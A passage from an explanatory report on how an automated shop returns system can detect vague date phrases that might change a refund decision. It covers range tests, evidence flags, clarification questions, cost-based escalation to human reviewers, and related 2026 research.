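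The range test wrongly flags "about three weeks ago", even though only the last day of the range is late and that day's probability in the earlier example was below 0.01. The shop can avoid such flags by leaving out unlikely values at the ends of each range. If it cuts off the latest 12.5% of the probability and the earliest 5%, the range becomes 14 to 26 days for "about three weeks" and 23 to 35 for "about a month". Only the range for "about a month" now crosses the limit. With the costs used earlier, these cuts send the same cases to an employee as the review band does, but the program needs only two numbers for each phrase.

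### Searching the whole range

Checking the two ends of the plausible range is enough only when the outcome changes at most once between them. Suppose a museum gives a discount to groups of 20 to 30, and an organiser writes that "about 25" people are coming. If the plausible range is 15 to 35, the group gets no discount at either end but gets one in the middle.

A solver can search the whole range, and Amazon's tool could probably do this already, because its premises can be inequalities. An and colleagues give the example of translating "at least $50" into a condition that the amount is 50 or more. If the models recorded "from 20 to 40 days" instead of 30, the solver should return "satisfiable", with one scenario where the customer gets a refund and one where they don't.

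The policy would have to state both that purchases up to 30 days old qualify and that older ones don't. If it stated only the first, a refusal would be satisfiable even for a purchase that was definitely 45 days old.

The range test depends on the assumed margin, just as the crossing probability does. If a model's range for "about five weeks" is 33 to 37 days, both ends fall after the deadline, so the shop refuses the refund without a flag. Past returns with known dates are a safer source for the range than a model's estimate.

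For a vague rule, the program can compare definitions instead of numbers. Boots worn once on a carpet might count as "unused" if the word means "never worn outdoors" but not if it means "never worn". *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) discusses a legal case about whether whale oil was fish oil. If one acceptable meaning of "fish" includes whales and another doesn't, a range test would flag the case. The court still had to decide, and it chose the everyday meaning, which included whales.

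### Earlier methods that test the outcome

No published system seems to run a policy across the plausible range of a vague phrase. The range test is therefore a proposal without results of its own, though researchers have used the same idea for other purposes.

The closest method comes from *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which calls evidence decision-critical if changing it could change the outcome. Suppose an application requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision for an applicant with a job, but an applicant without a job fails either way.

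To teach a small language model to recognise such evidence, the researchers made examples by editing one piece of evidence at a time, such as by removing, reversing or weakening it. The trained model was right in 68.3% of 207 test cases, up from 60.1% before training. Always answering "not critical" would have scored 58.9%. A shop whose return rule is already in code can run the rule to see whether the outcome would change, so it doesn't need a model to predict that. The method would be more useful for a rule that nobody has formalized.

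Medical researchers use a similar test when they rate evidence. *Systemic pharmacological interventions for Ménière's disease*, a review of drug treatments, checks the range of effects consistent with the data against the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The reviewers lower their rating by one level if the range includes both a trivial effect and an important benefit, and by more if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. *CINeMA* describes software that helps with this comparison once the user enters a threshold. The Ménière's review notes that choosing the threshold is difficult. A shop already knows its threshold but has to find the range.

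A company could also tell a language model to look for interpretations that change the outcome. *EJAI* (2026), which deals with transcripts about data centres and environmental justice, uses labelling instructions that require a flag only when an ambiguity "could materially change the code", meaning the label, and not merely when "another interpretation is imaginable". This is sensible, but it works only if the model finds the other interpretation, which doesn't happen when every model produces only the 30-day one.

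### What a flag should contain

An employee who sees only "low confidence" has to read the whole case again to find the problem. A useful flag shows which words caused the doubt and how they affect the decision:

| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| Phrase | "about a month ago" |
| Value assumed | 30 days, with a plausible range of 20 to 40 |
| Threshold | Refund if the purchase is no more than 30 days old |
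| Rival outcome | Refund at 30 days, refusal from 31 |
| Question | "What purchase date does your card statement show?" |

Giving a specific case along with the rule seems to help, at least when a language model is correcting an answer. Hall and Eiers had a model answer 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do. When a solver rejected an answer, telling the model which rule it had violated led to a final accuracy of 80.0%. Adding a concrete situation in which the answer broke the rule raised this to 98.5%. Nobody has shown that employees benefit as much, but "refusal from 31 days" is easier to check than a warning that the date is ambiguous.

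The flag should also explain why the system raised it. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, Habib and colleagues found that 81% of the explanations for detected errors named both the wrong item and the right one, so a reviewer could see the correction at once.

*SemTree* (2026) describes a screen where a reviewer can change one judgment and immediately see the new result. In one case, the system checked whether an online listing broke a rule about claims that a product makes people taller. It detected the claim but applied an exception for minors with a probability of 0.51, although the listing didn't mention children. If the reviewer changes that answer to "no", the screen shows that the listing breaks the rule. An employee could change 30 days to 35 in the same way.

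The instructions in *EJAI* also require the model to give its best answer along with the flag. This saves time, but a hurried reviewer may accept that answer without questioning it. Reviewers in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) first recorded their own judgments, which they could not change later. They then learned which passages the system had marked as uncertain and said whether a reasonable interpretation of those passages could overturn their judgment. A shop could use this slower procedure for expensive or disputed returns.

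### Looking up a record, asking the customer or sending the case to a reviewer

An order record is usually the best way to settle a date, because it is easy to check and doesn't depend on the customer's memory or honesty. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instructs a model never to treat a customer's word as proof of a condition that the policy depends on. The agent has to look the fact up and go by the record if it contradicts the customer. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent a refund for boots received as a gift or bought with cash, unless the shop had another way to verify the date.

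When there is no record, the customer may still have a bank statement or remember the day, but models often fail to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to look for ambiguity, yet rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. A shop's agent is usually given such documents, so the program should send the question whenever the range test raises a flag.

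If the shop asks "Did you buy them on or after 5 November?", giving the start of the 30-day window, the customer can work out which answer gets a refund. Asking for the date on a card statement reveals less and gives the shop something to verify. For less predictable phrases, a language model could write the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model with the possible interpretations and their probabilities, and asks it for questions that would best distinguish them.

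Every question takes up the customer's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value of Information* that an agent should ask only when the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the effort of answering. Suppose looking up a record costs the shop 0.10 and finds the date in 60% of flagged cases. Asking the customer costs 1 and settles half of the remaining cases, and having an employee review a case costs 5. If the shop tries these steps in that order, the average cost per case is 0.10 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 × 5) = 1.50, compared with 5 if every flagged case goes straight to an employee.

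Whether the last step is worthwhile also depends on how often the reviewer is right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a formula for a model that is ready to answer. It should pass the case on if its own chance of being right is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the reviewer's chance of being right, γ is the cost of the review and L is the cost of an error. With a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, a model should pass on any case where it is less than 90% sure if the reviewer is right 95% of the time. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time, that figure falls to 65%.

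A reviewer is unlikely to find the date of a cash purchase that the customer can't remember. The reviewer can only decide whether to give the customer the benefit of the doubt, and the shop could settle that for everyone with a rule about undocumented purchases. If the meaning of a word in the return rule is unclear, such as "unused", the system should skip the first two steps and send the case straight to someone with the authority to decide.
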